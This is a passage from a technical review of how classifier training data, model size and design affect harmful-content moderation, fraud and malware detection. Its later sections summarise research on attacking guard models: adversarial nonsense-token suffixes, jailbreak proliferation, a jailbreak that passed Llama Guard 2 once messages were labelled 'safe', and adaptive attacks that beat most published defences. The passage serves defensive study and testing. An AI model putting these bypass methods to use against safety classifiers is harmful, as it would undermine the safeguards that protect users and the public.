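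Active learning can still miss new types of harm that the classifier scores near zero. Markov and colleagues partly addressed this with red teaming and synthetic examples. They started with almost no self-harm data, so they used GPT-3 to write examples from templates that varied details such as the narrator and the type of text.

They also compared public, synthetic and live data more directly, by training classifiers on each combination and testing them on live traffic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table averages their results over eight categories of harm.

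| Training data | Standard training | Training that also used unlabelled live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 60,000 labelled live examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The live examples raised the average by 0.25, over three times as much as a slightly larger number of synthetic ones. The self-harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.62. The team added the live data last, so the largest training set was also the most realistic, and quantity could explain some of the gain. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because in a separate test the classifier got worse when the team added twice as much unchecked synthetic data as they had labelled data.

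The right-hand column shows the effect of a change in training method. A second small network was trained to distinguish public text from live traffic using the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier learned to make the two indistinguishable and still detect harm. This method aims to reduce the distance between the training data and the data in use, which is one of the terms in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. It needs no labels for the live text. When the only labelled examples were public, it helped a lot, though it only partly made up for the lack of realistic labels. Once the team had 60,000 labelled live examples, it added just 0.02.

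### From social media to chatbots

People also write to chatbots differently from how they write on social media: they ask questions, give instructions and sometimes attempt jailbreaks. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this difference matters, using 10,166 prompts collected over two weeks in spring 2023 from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. About 7% of the prompts were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

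The researchers trained the same small RoBERTa model on six older datasets, separately and combined, and then on half of ToxicChat. They tested every version on the other half.

| Training data | Precision | Detection rate | Jailbreak attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| Conversations with older chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
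| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Training on ToxicChat improved both precision and detection, so a different threshold can't explain the result. Among classifiers trained on the older datasets, the one trained on chatbot conversations had the best F1 score. It scored higher than a classifier trained on all six datasets combined, which suggests that the less relevant data diluted the chatbot conversations.

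In one comparison, using a larger model did not make up for training on the wrong kind of text. Lin and colleagues tested ToxDectRoberta, an existing classifier built by training the larger version of RoBERTa on tweets. Its precision was 75.9%, the same as that of the small model trained on ToxicChat, but it caught only 22.4% of the toxic prompts.

The 83.5% for jailbreaks is probably too optimistic, because Lin and colleagues split the prompts at random into a training half and a test half, which is the weakest way to hold out attacks. The same four researchers also labelled both halves, which gives their training data an advantage over datasets that define toxicity differently.

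Labelled live traffic from one service may also be of limited use for another. OpenAI's moderation tool grew out of Markov and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on OpenAI's own traffic, but it caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, and Perspective caught 2.7%. The OpenAI tool's precision was 84.3%, so OpenAI had evidently set a high threshold for flagging content, and its list of forbidden content differed from the one the ToxicChat researchers used. Developers of guard models have since used public conversation data like ToxicChat's, though it still comes from other people's chatbots.

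Lin and colleagues also tried changing the design, by letting the classifier read Vicuna's answer along with the prompt. They expected a refusal or a toxic answer to indicate a toxic prompt. F1 rose from 72.1 to 72.6, which is within the noise. Dinan and colleagues had gained 7 points by adding context, but in their test, whether a message was offensive often depended on the context. Lin and colleagues had labelled the prompts, and most toxic prompts are recognisable without the answer.

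### Fewer and better labels

All of these methods rely on people to say what is harmful, and people disagree. Simple agreement rates hide how much. Lin and colleagues' annotators agreed on 96% of a trial batch in which 7% of prompts were toxic, but two people who each flagged 7% at random would agree about 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed rate of agreement and c for the rate expected by chance:

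κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

If the 96% is an average over pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.71. That is respectable but leaves plenty of disagreement.

Markov and colleagues ran into the same problem when they checked their annotators' work. Agreement on randomly chosen texts looked excellent because nearly all the texts were harmless. They switched to auditing 10 texts per category that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the classifier rated as probably harmful. To find other mistakes, they split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They marked a text as suspect if its label differed from the classifier's prediction. They then checked a sample of the suspect texts and, if more than 30% had wrong labels, sent all the suspect texts back for relabelling.

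More realistic examples can be harder to label. In Vidgen and colleagues' work, agreement on labels, measured on a scale similar to kappa, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two, when annotators worked from real hateful content and wrote more subtle or implicit examples. Extra labels for the same text can help, but they leave less money for new texts. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* examines this trade-off for test data and warns that the wrong balance can produce unreliable conclusions even on a larger budget. It also questions whether subjective matters such as harmful intent have a single right label.

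In August 2025, Google Research (2025) published a method in which developers pay experts for a few hundred labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by joejoe1313 (2025) named after Google's post, describes the steps. A language model first labels a large pool of text. The method then groups similar texts and looks for overlap between those labelled harmful and those labelled harmless. Experts label only these confusing cases, the developer retrains the model on their labels, and the process repeats until the model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, stops rising.

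A model trained on 250 to 450 expert labels, gathered over five or six rounds, agreed with experts 55% to 65% better than when it was trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels, which is 200 to 400 times as much data. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to Google's production systems, where quality stayed the same or improved. The experiment changed both who labelled the texts and which texts they labelled, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Markov and colleagues isolated the effect of selecting texts by comparing it with random choice, and found a large effect.

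Google tried two model sizes, and joejoe1313 lists an improvement only for the larger, which has 3.25 billion parameters. The smaller one probably gained little. If so, the benefit of good labels depends on model size, perhaps because a model needs enough general knowledge before it can learn from a few hundred difficult cases what to allow and what to flag. Two sizes are too few to show how large a model must be, and even the larger one is small for a language model in 2025.

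Above that point, good labels may replace a lot of scale. *CoPE* (2025) presents a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a content policy and applies it to a text. Its developers built the training set around unambiguous labels and used contradictory examples to make the model interpret the policy it is given instead of memorising one. Across seven types of harm, it matched or beat the most advanced general models at about 1% of their size. Small models can also do well without special training. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) gave seven language models the moderation rules of Bluesky, a social network, and compared their decisions with those of human moderators and annotators. Three were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and their accuracy overlapped with that of the proprietary models.

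## Fraud detection: late labels, tests in time order and larger payment models

Banks and payment companies get many of their fraud labels from cardholders who dispute charges they did not make, whereas content moderators have to pay people for most of their labels. But the disputes arrive weeks after the payment, and by then the fraudsters may have changed their methods. Fraud is also rare, at about 1 in 1,000 payments according to Stripe's *How we built it*, a 2023 post about the payment company's fraud detector, Radar. The post gives Radar's false-positive rate as 0.1%. At those rates, about half of the payments Radar blocks would be legitimate even if it caught every fraud.

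### Late labels and selective labels

A bank's investigators can produce labels much sooner, but they have time to check only a few payments. They mostly check those the classifier has flagged and rarely look at ones it scored as safe, so the classifier determines which payments get these early labels. The delayed labels cover nearly all payments but describe the fraud of several weeks ago. They also contain mistakes because, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, some customers rarely check their statements. The bank may also never learn that a payment it blocked was legitimate, because customers only dispute payments that went through.

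The simplest approach is to pool all the labels and train one classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, instead trained one classifier on recent feedback and another on the delayed labels, then combined their scores. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same design. With F for the feedback classifier's score, D for the delayed classifier's score and w for a weight between 0 and 1:

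score = w · F + (1 − w) · D

A bank might handle 100,000 payments a day, check 100 suspicious ones and get labels for the rest a week late. In a week, it gets 700 labels as feedback from its checks and about 700,000 delayed labels. If it trains a classifier on both sets together, the feedback makes up 0.1% of the data and has little influence, although it contains the only evidence about this week's fraud. Training on feedback alone wouldn't work well either, because it includes hardly any ordinary payments.

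Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that the combined classifiers raised more precise alerts than a single classifier trained on the pooled labels. Both approaches used the same labels, so the gain came from the architecture, though this architecture makes better use of recent data.

They measured alert precision, the share of a day's alerts that are frauds. If investigators can check 100 payments a day, the classifier flags the 100 with the highest scores. If 30 of those are frauds, out of 200 frauds that day, alert precision is 30% and the detection rate is 15%. Because the number of alerts is fixed, moving the threshold can't improve the score, and a classifier with higher alert precision also has a higher detection rate and fewer false positives. The measure also reflects the practical limit on how many cases a fraud team can investigate.

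### When training data must come before test data

A test can use the right measure and still mislead if the classifier has trained on examples newer than the ones it is tested on. The clearest demonstration comes from malicious phone apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. They first mixed the three years together, trained on nine-tenths of the apps and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested every app. The original developers had tested in a similar way. They then trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of the next two years.

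The table shows F1 scores for three classifiers. DREBIN gives a weight to each of many features of an app's code. MaMaDroid uses patterns in how parts of the code call one another. The third is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. The last two columns show the results when the researchers kept retraining with labels for new apps.

| Classifier | Years mixed | Time order, no updates | Labels for 1% of new apps | Labels for all new apps |
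|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | similar to DREBIN | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |

The ranking changed as well as the scores. MaMaDroid had the best published result, an F1 of up to 0.99, but came last here. The neural network and DREBIN looked about equal when the years were mixed, but the network did better when they were tested in time order over two years. The two raised almost the same number of false alarms, 968 and 965, and the network missed 15% fewer malicious apps, so this was a real gain from architecture. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, however, so a developer who retrains every month might reasonably prefer it.

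Mixing the years favours some designs because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of most families in both the training set and the test set, which rewards a classifier for memorising families. In real use, new families keep appearing, and memorising the old ones helps much less. A more flexible design may memorise better, and its developers can mistake this for better malware detection. If the harmless apps come from different years than the malicious ones, a classifier can also score well by learning to tell the years apart, for example from functions that a newer version of Android introduced.

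An unrealistically high share of malware in a test can completely hide how a classifier gets worse over time. MaMaDroid's 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of both the training and test apps malicious, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even when tested in time order. A classifier that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test.

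New labels made up for some differences in design but not others. The 1% column shows results with only 709 new labels over two years, for the apps the classifier was least certain about. These labels raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.71, above that of the neural network without updates. But MaMaDroid still scored lower with all 71,988 new labels than DREBIN did with 709. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, found that even retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

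Card-fraud researchers generally separate training and test data by date, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). This is not quite enough to make a test realistic, because banks have to wait for fraud labels. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) notes that fraud studies often ignore this wait, known as verification latency. For example, an experiment that trains on all of Monday's frauds and tests on Tuesday's payments is in time order, but no bank could do this, because on Tuesday it would not yet know about most of Monday's frauds. Such an experiment would also make frequent retraining look more useful than it is.

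Information from the future can also leak in through a single field. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes a model that the Brazilian bank Nubank uses to predict which customers will fall behind on payments. The bank learns the outcome six months later. Its engineers compared current records with old snapshots and found that early repayments of some purchases had changed the timestamps of past transactions, so the timestamps contained information about what happened next. A larger model is probably better at exploiting such information, so a leak can look like a gain from scale.

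### Stripe's two upgrades

Stripe, which sells fraud detection to merchants, has reported two large changes to its fraud detection system, Radar. It has not released the data behind either result, so outsiders cannot check them. Until mid-2022, Radar combined a neural network with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The trees were slow to retrain and did not work well with newer techniques, but removing them alone would have reduced recall by 1.5%, which Stripe considered unacceptable. Its engineers replaced the whole system with a neural network divided into parallel branches, after finding that adding too many layers risked making the network memorise noise.

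The new design cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. This made it practical to train on ten times as many transactions, which Stripe says brought "significant model improvements", though it gives no figure. Stripe also says extra data had not produced such large gains with XGBoost. If so, the new architecture helped mainly by letting Stripe use more data. The extra data were also real payments from Stripe's own network, so the experiment doesn't show whether realism or quantity mattered more.

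The second change came in 2025, when Stripe announced a foundation model for payments, a general model trained on tens of billions of transactions that the company can adapt to many tasks. An early use was to detect card testing, in which fraudsters try stolen cards to learn which still work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, reports that the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. That is a relative increase of 64%, the same figure Stripe's announcement gives for attacks on large businesses.

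That would be a very large gain, but Stripe quotes both detection rates without a false-positive rate, so part of it could come from a lower threshold. Stripe says in an earlier post that card networks provide no labels for card testing, so it had to develop its own labelling method. A detection rate based on such labels leaves out any attacks that the method missed. The foundation model also uses the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant. Stripe therefore changed both the training data and the design, and probably the model's size, so these figures can't show which change mattered most.

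### Payment models that vary size and data separately

Other companies have published experiments that separate these factors better. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 24 billion events from customer accounts at Revolut, a digital bank. The events included payments, app use and messages from the bank. The table compares each model with Revolut's existing fraud model.

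| Parameters | Change in precision | Change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | +0.3% | +33% |
| 100 million | +12% | +66% |
| 1 billion | +17% | +65% |

The first tenfold increase in size helped a lot. The second raised precision slightly and left the detection rate about the same.

Adding customer information improved the model more than making it larger. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained the smallest model with and without a profile of each customer, which included the type of account, the region and the dates of early milestones. The profile raised precision by 47% and the detection rate by 86%, while making the model 100 times larger raised them by only 16% and 23%. Judging by these figures, the small model without the profile would have done roughly 30% worse than the existing fraud model on both measures.

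Scale also did not make up for missing information in a test on detecting money laundering. Revolut's existing system uses connections between customers, while PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately. A simple classifier built on PRAGMA's billion-parameter version scored 47% lower than the existing system. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing connections, but add that the existing system had plenty of labelled examples to learn from.

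In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) varied data quantity and model size separately on card payments at Visa. Performance kept rising as they added more cardholders' transactions, but the gains from a larger model shrank and then levelled off. They also compared designs, training on 24 months of payments and testing on a later month. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, scored 2.12 times as high as Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal payments. When they replaced the transformer with two older types of network, those scored 1.44 and 1.40 times as high as the existing system. The data and inputs were the same, so the transformer's lead of almost 50% over the better of the two is strong evidence that architecture can improve detection.

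Neither company publishes its absolute scores, so the size of any reported gain depends on the old system's performance and the measure used. Visa's researchers report a 111% improvement for TREASURE but 22% for *TransactionGPT* (2025), another Visa model, on a different measure of anomaly detection.

At Nubank, Braithwaite and colleagues compared models with 24 million and 330 million parameters, each trained on 20 million labelled examples. Measured by AUROC, the smaller model beat a tree-based model trained on 203 million examples by 0.37%, and the larger one beat it by 0.62%. Both improved with more labelled examples, and the larger one improved more, which suggests that a developer with little data will gain less from a larger model. However, this was a test of credit risk, where customers have less reason to disguise themselves than fraudsters do.

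In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained about 600 models to predict shoppers' next actions and measured how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × events, so at a fixed budget, doubling one means halving the other. The best ratio was 344 events per parameter at the smallest budget and 36 at the largest, which was 10,000 times as big. Over that range, the best use of ten times more compute was to make the model about 4 times as large and train it on about 2.4 times as many events. Small projects should therefore use more data relative to model size than large ones. Even the largest budget was tiny compared with those of language models, and the models were trained on unlabelled retail events, so the result doesn't show how many fraud labels a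 bank needs.

### Large models that never trained on payments

Larger payment models usually also train on more real transactions, so they can gain from both scale and realism. General language models help separate the two effects, because they are large but learned mostly from ordinary text. Size alone was of little use in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), where such models did far worse than specialised methods when researchers simply prompted them to identify fraud. On one dataset, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model, did no better than random guessing. Results improved greatly when the researchers cut the prompt to a few informative features and added similar past transactions with their labels.

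Braithwaite and colleagues also tried Qwen3 in Nubank's system, training it on the bank's data. Versions with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters both scored about 0.4% below Nubank's own transformer, which had learned only from transactions, and took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train. Much of the gap in scores came from how the models represented payments. Nubank's format is compact enough for its model to read 81 transactions at once, while Qwen3 could read 24. When the researchers limited Nubank's model to 28, its score fell by 0.36%.

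### A live test at Ant International

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a large payment model reduces fraud in practice. From June to October 2026, the payments company Ant International randomly assigned live transactions to a system using XGBoost, an earlier neural network, or a new model with about 7 billion parameters, which uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task.

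For the first eight weeks, the systems only scored payments, so no labels were lost to blocking. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 16.5% for the earlier network and 7.4% for XGBoost. Each system then began intervening in 0.5% of payments. Chargebacks, the money returned to cardholders after disputes, were 28% lower with the new model than with XGBoost, or 26% lower after adjusting for differences in transaction dates. Ant's headline figure is a 37.88% reduction in overall losses across the businesses in the test. The 28% is easier to interpret because it covers only the period when the systems were intervening.

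The live test compared whole systems, but Han and colleagues also tested the parts offline. The new model combines the payment histories of the user, card and device with the current payment's details and a map of connections between users. The table shows how much fraud the model placed in the top 0.5% when they removed some of these inputs.

| Inputs | Fraud in the top 0.5% |
|---|---|
| All three | 10.1% |
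| Without connections between users | 5.5% |
| Without details of the current payment | 4.4% |
| Without payment histories | 1.8% |
| Details of the current payment only | 0.3% |

The results varied considerably between training runs, but the drop without histories is too large to be noise. In one case that helps explain the drop, a fraudster whose payment had failed tried again with a different card, then changed both the card and the device, and succeeded two minutes after the first attempt. The final payment might look ordinary on its own, but all three attempts came from the same IP address, so a model given the history can connect them.

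The histories also reduced the need for fraud labels. Han and colleagues first trained the part of the model that reads histories to match the start of each one with what happened later, which requires no labels. They then compared this pretrained model with the same architecture trained from scratch on labelled fraud. For two groups of merchants, the pretrained model did better with a quarter of the labels than the model trained from scratch did with all of them. At AlipayHK, an Ant business with only 732 examples of fraud for training, the pretrained model caught 27.8% of fraud with a tenth of the labels, while the other model caught 10.4% with all of them.

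Ant could sometimes use unlabelled histories from a different business than the one where it would use the model. Histories averaged 8 events in one of the two groups and 30 in the other. When the group with shorter histories had only a tenth of its labels, pretraining on the other group's histories caught 8.7% of fraud, compared with 6.1% for pretraining on its own. With a quarter of the labels, pretraining on its own histories caught 7.9%, compared with 6.9% for the other group's, and an equal mixture of the two did best, at 9.1%.

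## Training on attacks compared with using a larger model

Most of the payment experiments replayed old transactions, so fraudsters could not respond to a better model. To compare training on attacks with using a larger model, researchers have to attack classifiers of many sizes, train them on those attacks and then attack them again. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) did this with language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) measured how much a classifier of fixed size could learn from one example of each kind of jailbreak.

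### How Howe and colleagues attacked their classifiers

The researchers used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models suit this kind of comparison because they all learned from the same text. The researchers trained each model on six tasks with two possible answers: recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, and two simple exercises in matching passwords and comparing word lengths. Before any attack, every model got more than 85% of cases right on each task except the two conversation tasks, where none reached 75%.

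The main attack adds ten nonsense tokens to a text and revises them step by step, using the classifier's internal calculations to find changes that push it towards the wrong answer. An attacker can do this to a published guard model but usually not to a company's private classifier. The attack success rate is the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

Howe and colleagues attacked both classes of text, trying to make good mail look like spam as well as the reverse. A classifier therefore couldn't resist the attacks just by labelling every message with a strange ending as spam. A real filter might use a similar rule, because its operator mainly worries about harmful text getting through. But the researchers concluded that rejecting text that is very improbable according to a language model would not work well alone. Ordinary texts varied so much in improbability that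 any cut-off would have blocked many of them or missed many attacks. In a sample of 21 texts, one of the attacks raised the peak improbability of only 2.

### What size did without attack data

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a blog post on the team's early results, reports that larger classifiers were usually but not always harder to fool. On film reviews, a model twice did worse than the next smaller one. On spam, models with more than 100 million parameters did markedly better than smaller ones, but results then improved little until about 1 billion.

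Chance also had a large effect. The researchers trained classifiers from several versions of the same model, all taken from the last 3% of its original training, and found that their resistance to attack varied a lot. According to the post, these random differences could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes even of increasing it tenfold. If a developer trains one small and one large classifier and the large one is more robust, the difference may be due to chance, so it is worth training several of each size.

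Size also affects how much an attacker gains from a longer search. With ρ for the attack success rate and κ for the attacker's compute, Howe and colleagues fitted this relationship:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κ^a

The left side is the odds of success, *c* is a constant, and *a* measures how quickly the odds rise with the attacker's compute. If *a* were 0.5, an attacker who used 100 times as much compute would multiply the odds by 10, which would raise a 1% success rate to about 9%. Against the main attack, larger Pythia models generally had a lower *a* on spam, reviews and both conversation tasks. Size made almost no difference on the password and word-length tasks. With another attack, the larger models had a higher *a* on spam, so the benefit of size depended on the attack as well as the task.

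More recent models show the same inconsistency. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models (which score a chatbot's answers during training) with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and an attack that inserted sentences succeeded more often on larger models. However, the three models started from different releases of Meta's Llama, so size was not the only difference. Howe and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger Qwen2.5 models did better on a test built from harmful requests, before and after an attack.

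### What training on attacks added

The researchers then used adversarial training, in repeated rounds:

1. They attacked 200 texts from the training set.
2. They added the results, with the correct labels, to a growing pool of attacked texts.
3. They trained the classifier on 1,000 texts. Up to 800 came from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and ones the classifier found difficult, and the rest were unmodified.
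4. They repeated the process with a longer search, going from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last.

Training on attacks made classifiers of every size much harder to fool and made the advantage of larger models far more consistent. In the early experiments on film reviews, the team trained classifiers against a 10-step attack and tested them against a 30-step one. The attack's success rate against the larger models fell to 50% after three rounds of training and below 20% after ten, while its success rate against the smaller models levelled off at around 50% after ten. On spam, the success rate fell below 30% within ten rounds even for the smaller models.

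Training against the main attack maintained or improved the classifiers' accuracy on unmodified examples, whereas precision fell in Dinan and colleagues' experiment with human attackers. But accuracy on a balanced task might not show a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### Which is better for the same compute

Howe and colleagues conclude that adversarial training uses compute much more efficiently than a larger model does. They report clear gains in robustness from adversarial training that used 0.5% as much compute as pretraining, the general training a model gets before it learns a particular task. Each Pythia model learned from 300 billion tokens regardless of its size, so doubling the size would have doubled the compute for pretraining. That extra compute is 200 times what the adversarial training used, and its benefit is uncertain.

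That comparison overstates the cost of using a larger model, because most developers of safety classifiers start from an already pretrained model and don't pay for pretraining again when they choose a larger one. They do pay more to train it on their own task and to run it on every message, whereas adversarial training doesn't make a classifier more expensive to run.

When a developer trains on attacks, the best model size depends on whether attacked texts or compute is scarcer. Larger models learned more from the same number of attacked texts, so they needed fewer. But a model ten times as large needs about ten times as much compute for each text it trains on and each step of the search for attacks. Larger models didn't need few enough attacks to make up for this, so smaller models became robust with less compute.

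Human attackers are slow and expensive, so a developer who relies on them has few examples and good reason to use a larger model. Howe and colleagues call the advantage of size in this situation "profound". If a program can produce attacks cheaply, a smaller model trained for more rounds may be the better choice. The attack success rate seemed to level off higher for smaller models, but the researchers note that they would need to train them for many more rounds to be sure.

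In Nubank's test on missed loan repayments, by contrast, using a larger model seemed to help less when labels were scarce. The attacks here were probably easier to learn from, since nearly all of them trained the classifier to ignore a meaningless ending. Missed loan repayments have many causes, and a model may need many examples to learn them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute

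An attacker can respond to more adversarial training by using more compute on each text. Suppose that when the defender multiplies adversarial training compute by k, the attacker has to multiply compute per text by k^s to keep the same success rate. If s is below 1, the attacker's compute increases by a smaller factor than the defender's. With s at 0.7, for example, ten times as much adversarial training would force the attacker to use only about five times as much compute per text.

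Howe and colleagues estimated s from the compute an attacker needs to reach a 5% success rate. On film reviews, s was below 1 for all model sizes, so attackers gained more from added compute than defenders did. On spam, it was about 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones. Increasing model size did not clearly improve s, but it raised the amount of compute attackers needed at the start. After adversarial training, attacking a larger model took more compute, even as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain it. The researchers think this could eventually favour defenders, although in their experiments overall, adding compute to attacks had more effect than adding it to adversarial training.

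These ratios don't show prices in dollars. A hundredfold increase in the cost of an attack hardly matters if the attack costs a cent, but it may stop most people if the attack already costs thousands of dollars. The defender also pays for training once, while the attackers' figures are for a single text. A spammer who needs a new string for every message pays much more than one who can reuse the same string.

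### Attacks that differ from the training attacks

Howe and colleagues also changed the attack after training. The table summarises the results for the Pythia models.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of up to 64 steps | The same search with 128 steps | All sizes became more robust, and larger ones kept their lead |
| Nonsense at the end of the text | Nonsense placed nearer the middle | Larger models kept improving, while some small ones stalled or got worse |
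| Random strings | Strings found by the step-by-step search | Little protection at any size |

Moving the nonsense tokens away from the end of the text tests what the classifiers had learned. A model that had only learned to ignore the last ten tokens would fail, and this may be what happened to the smallest classifier trained on film reviews. Larger models seem to have learned something more general. This supports combining a larger model with attack data, even though increasing model size alone did little.

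The last row is less clear. In the early blog post, models with more than about 100 million parameters gained some protection from training on random strings, while smaller ones gained little. In the later experiments, the smaller models benefited more, and only one model on either task got the attack success rate below 50%. Random strings are both a different kind of attack and a much weaker one, and the experiment can't show which difference limited the protection. A developer therefore can't count on weak, easily generated attacks to prepare a classifier for strong ones.

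### Learning from one example of each jailbreak

Howe and colleagues used 200 attacks in their first round of training. A company that has just discovered a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. Peng and colleagues studied this situation using six jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small models from Meta and Mistral. They assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer soon after sending it but not in time to stop it.

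Peng and colleagues gave each successful jailbreak to a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model summarised the strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, producing about 1,000 variants per strategy, a step they call "jailbreak proliferation". They mixed the variants with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat and retrained Llama Guard 2, Meta's guard model with 8 billion parameters, on the mixture. They then adjusted the threshold so that the system refused the same share of harmless training prompts as before.

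With one observed example per strategy, retraining cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same kinds of attack and more than 15 on new ones. The paper also expresses these cuts as percentages, 99.6% and 93.6%. The percentages make the results look closer than they are, because 6.4% of the original success rate remained on new kinds of attack, about 16 times the 0.4% that remained on the same kinds.

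The gap comes from how much the test attacks differed from the observed ones. In the first test, the attacker used the same version of a strategy to ask for something else. The generated variants were designed to cover this case, so the guard had already trained on very similar attacks. In the second test, the attacker also changed the disguise, for example by using a different code or adding misspellings. The guard had to recognise the strategy in a form that differed from the observed example and usually from its variants too.

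The "new" attacks were therefore new versions of six known strategies. Peng and colleagues did not test a strategy that the guard had never encountered, so the factor of 15 is weak evidence of how it would handle an entirely new kind of jailbreak. The factor of 240 is also imprecise. The first test had at most 1,800 attempts, with 100 requests for each strategy and chatbot, so a 240-fold cut leaves at most seven successes. A few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

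### How much the generated variants mattered

To isolate the effect of the variants, Peng and colleagues also retrained the guard on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeating them until the training set was the same size. Averaged over both tests, the attack success rate was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. The guard's design and the amount of training were the same, so the roughly ninefold reduction came from variety in the attack data.

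The size of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, going from the weakest writer to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, though not steadily. Many of the variants were flawed. Some had lost the harmful request or garbled the original disguise, but the guard still learned from the set as a whole. Peng and colleagues did not vary the guard's size, so they can't say whether a larger guard would have needed fewer variants.

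The researchers also compared the retrained guard with two other designs. Text-matching rules written by a language model blocked known attacks almost as well as the retrained guard, but did much worse on new versions. So did a simple classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt. The retrained guard had the best results in both tests, with a minimal increase in refusals. However, a language model used as a guard can follow an attacker's instructions instead of judging them. One strategy never got past Llama Guard 2 until the researchers added a note to each message saying that it was safe.

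The low refusal rate may be partly due to training on realistic ordinary data. Llama Guard 2 had probably not trained on WildChat before, and the researchers used WildChat both to retrain it and to measure refusals. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to WildChat, and the guard might refuse more often on another company's traffic.

### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic tried the same method on attacks by people. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its first classifiers. The company split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants it generated from the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell about 20-fold, from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes the test more realistic than splitting at random, though the same red-teamers may have used similar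 techniques throughout.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, but putting it into service could take days. According to the report, adjusting the classifiers to fix a vulnerability usually takes 1 to 10 days. If an attack exposes a more basic weakness, the fix could take weeks or months because it may require a new design.

Retraining also raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would fix much of this. Advanced biology questions are far closer to the forbidden topics than most of WildChat is, which may be why the problem did not show up in Peng and colleagues' results.

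Quick retraining only helps if somebody notices the jailbreak before it does serious damage. Anthropic assumed that a person trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which would repeatedly interrupt such a project. If a single answer could cause great harm, retraining afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

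Nobody in either test studied the retrained guard and looked for a new way past it. Peng and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, and the red-teamers in Anthropic's later half had been trying to beat the old classifier. Howe and colleagues made new attacks on each retrained classifier, but used only nonsense strings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

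## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers: size, quantity and variety measured separately

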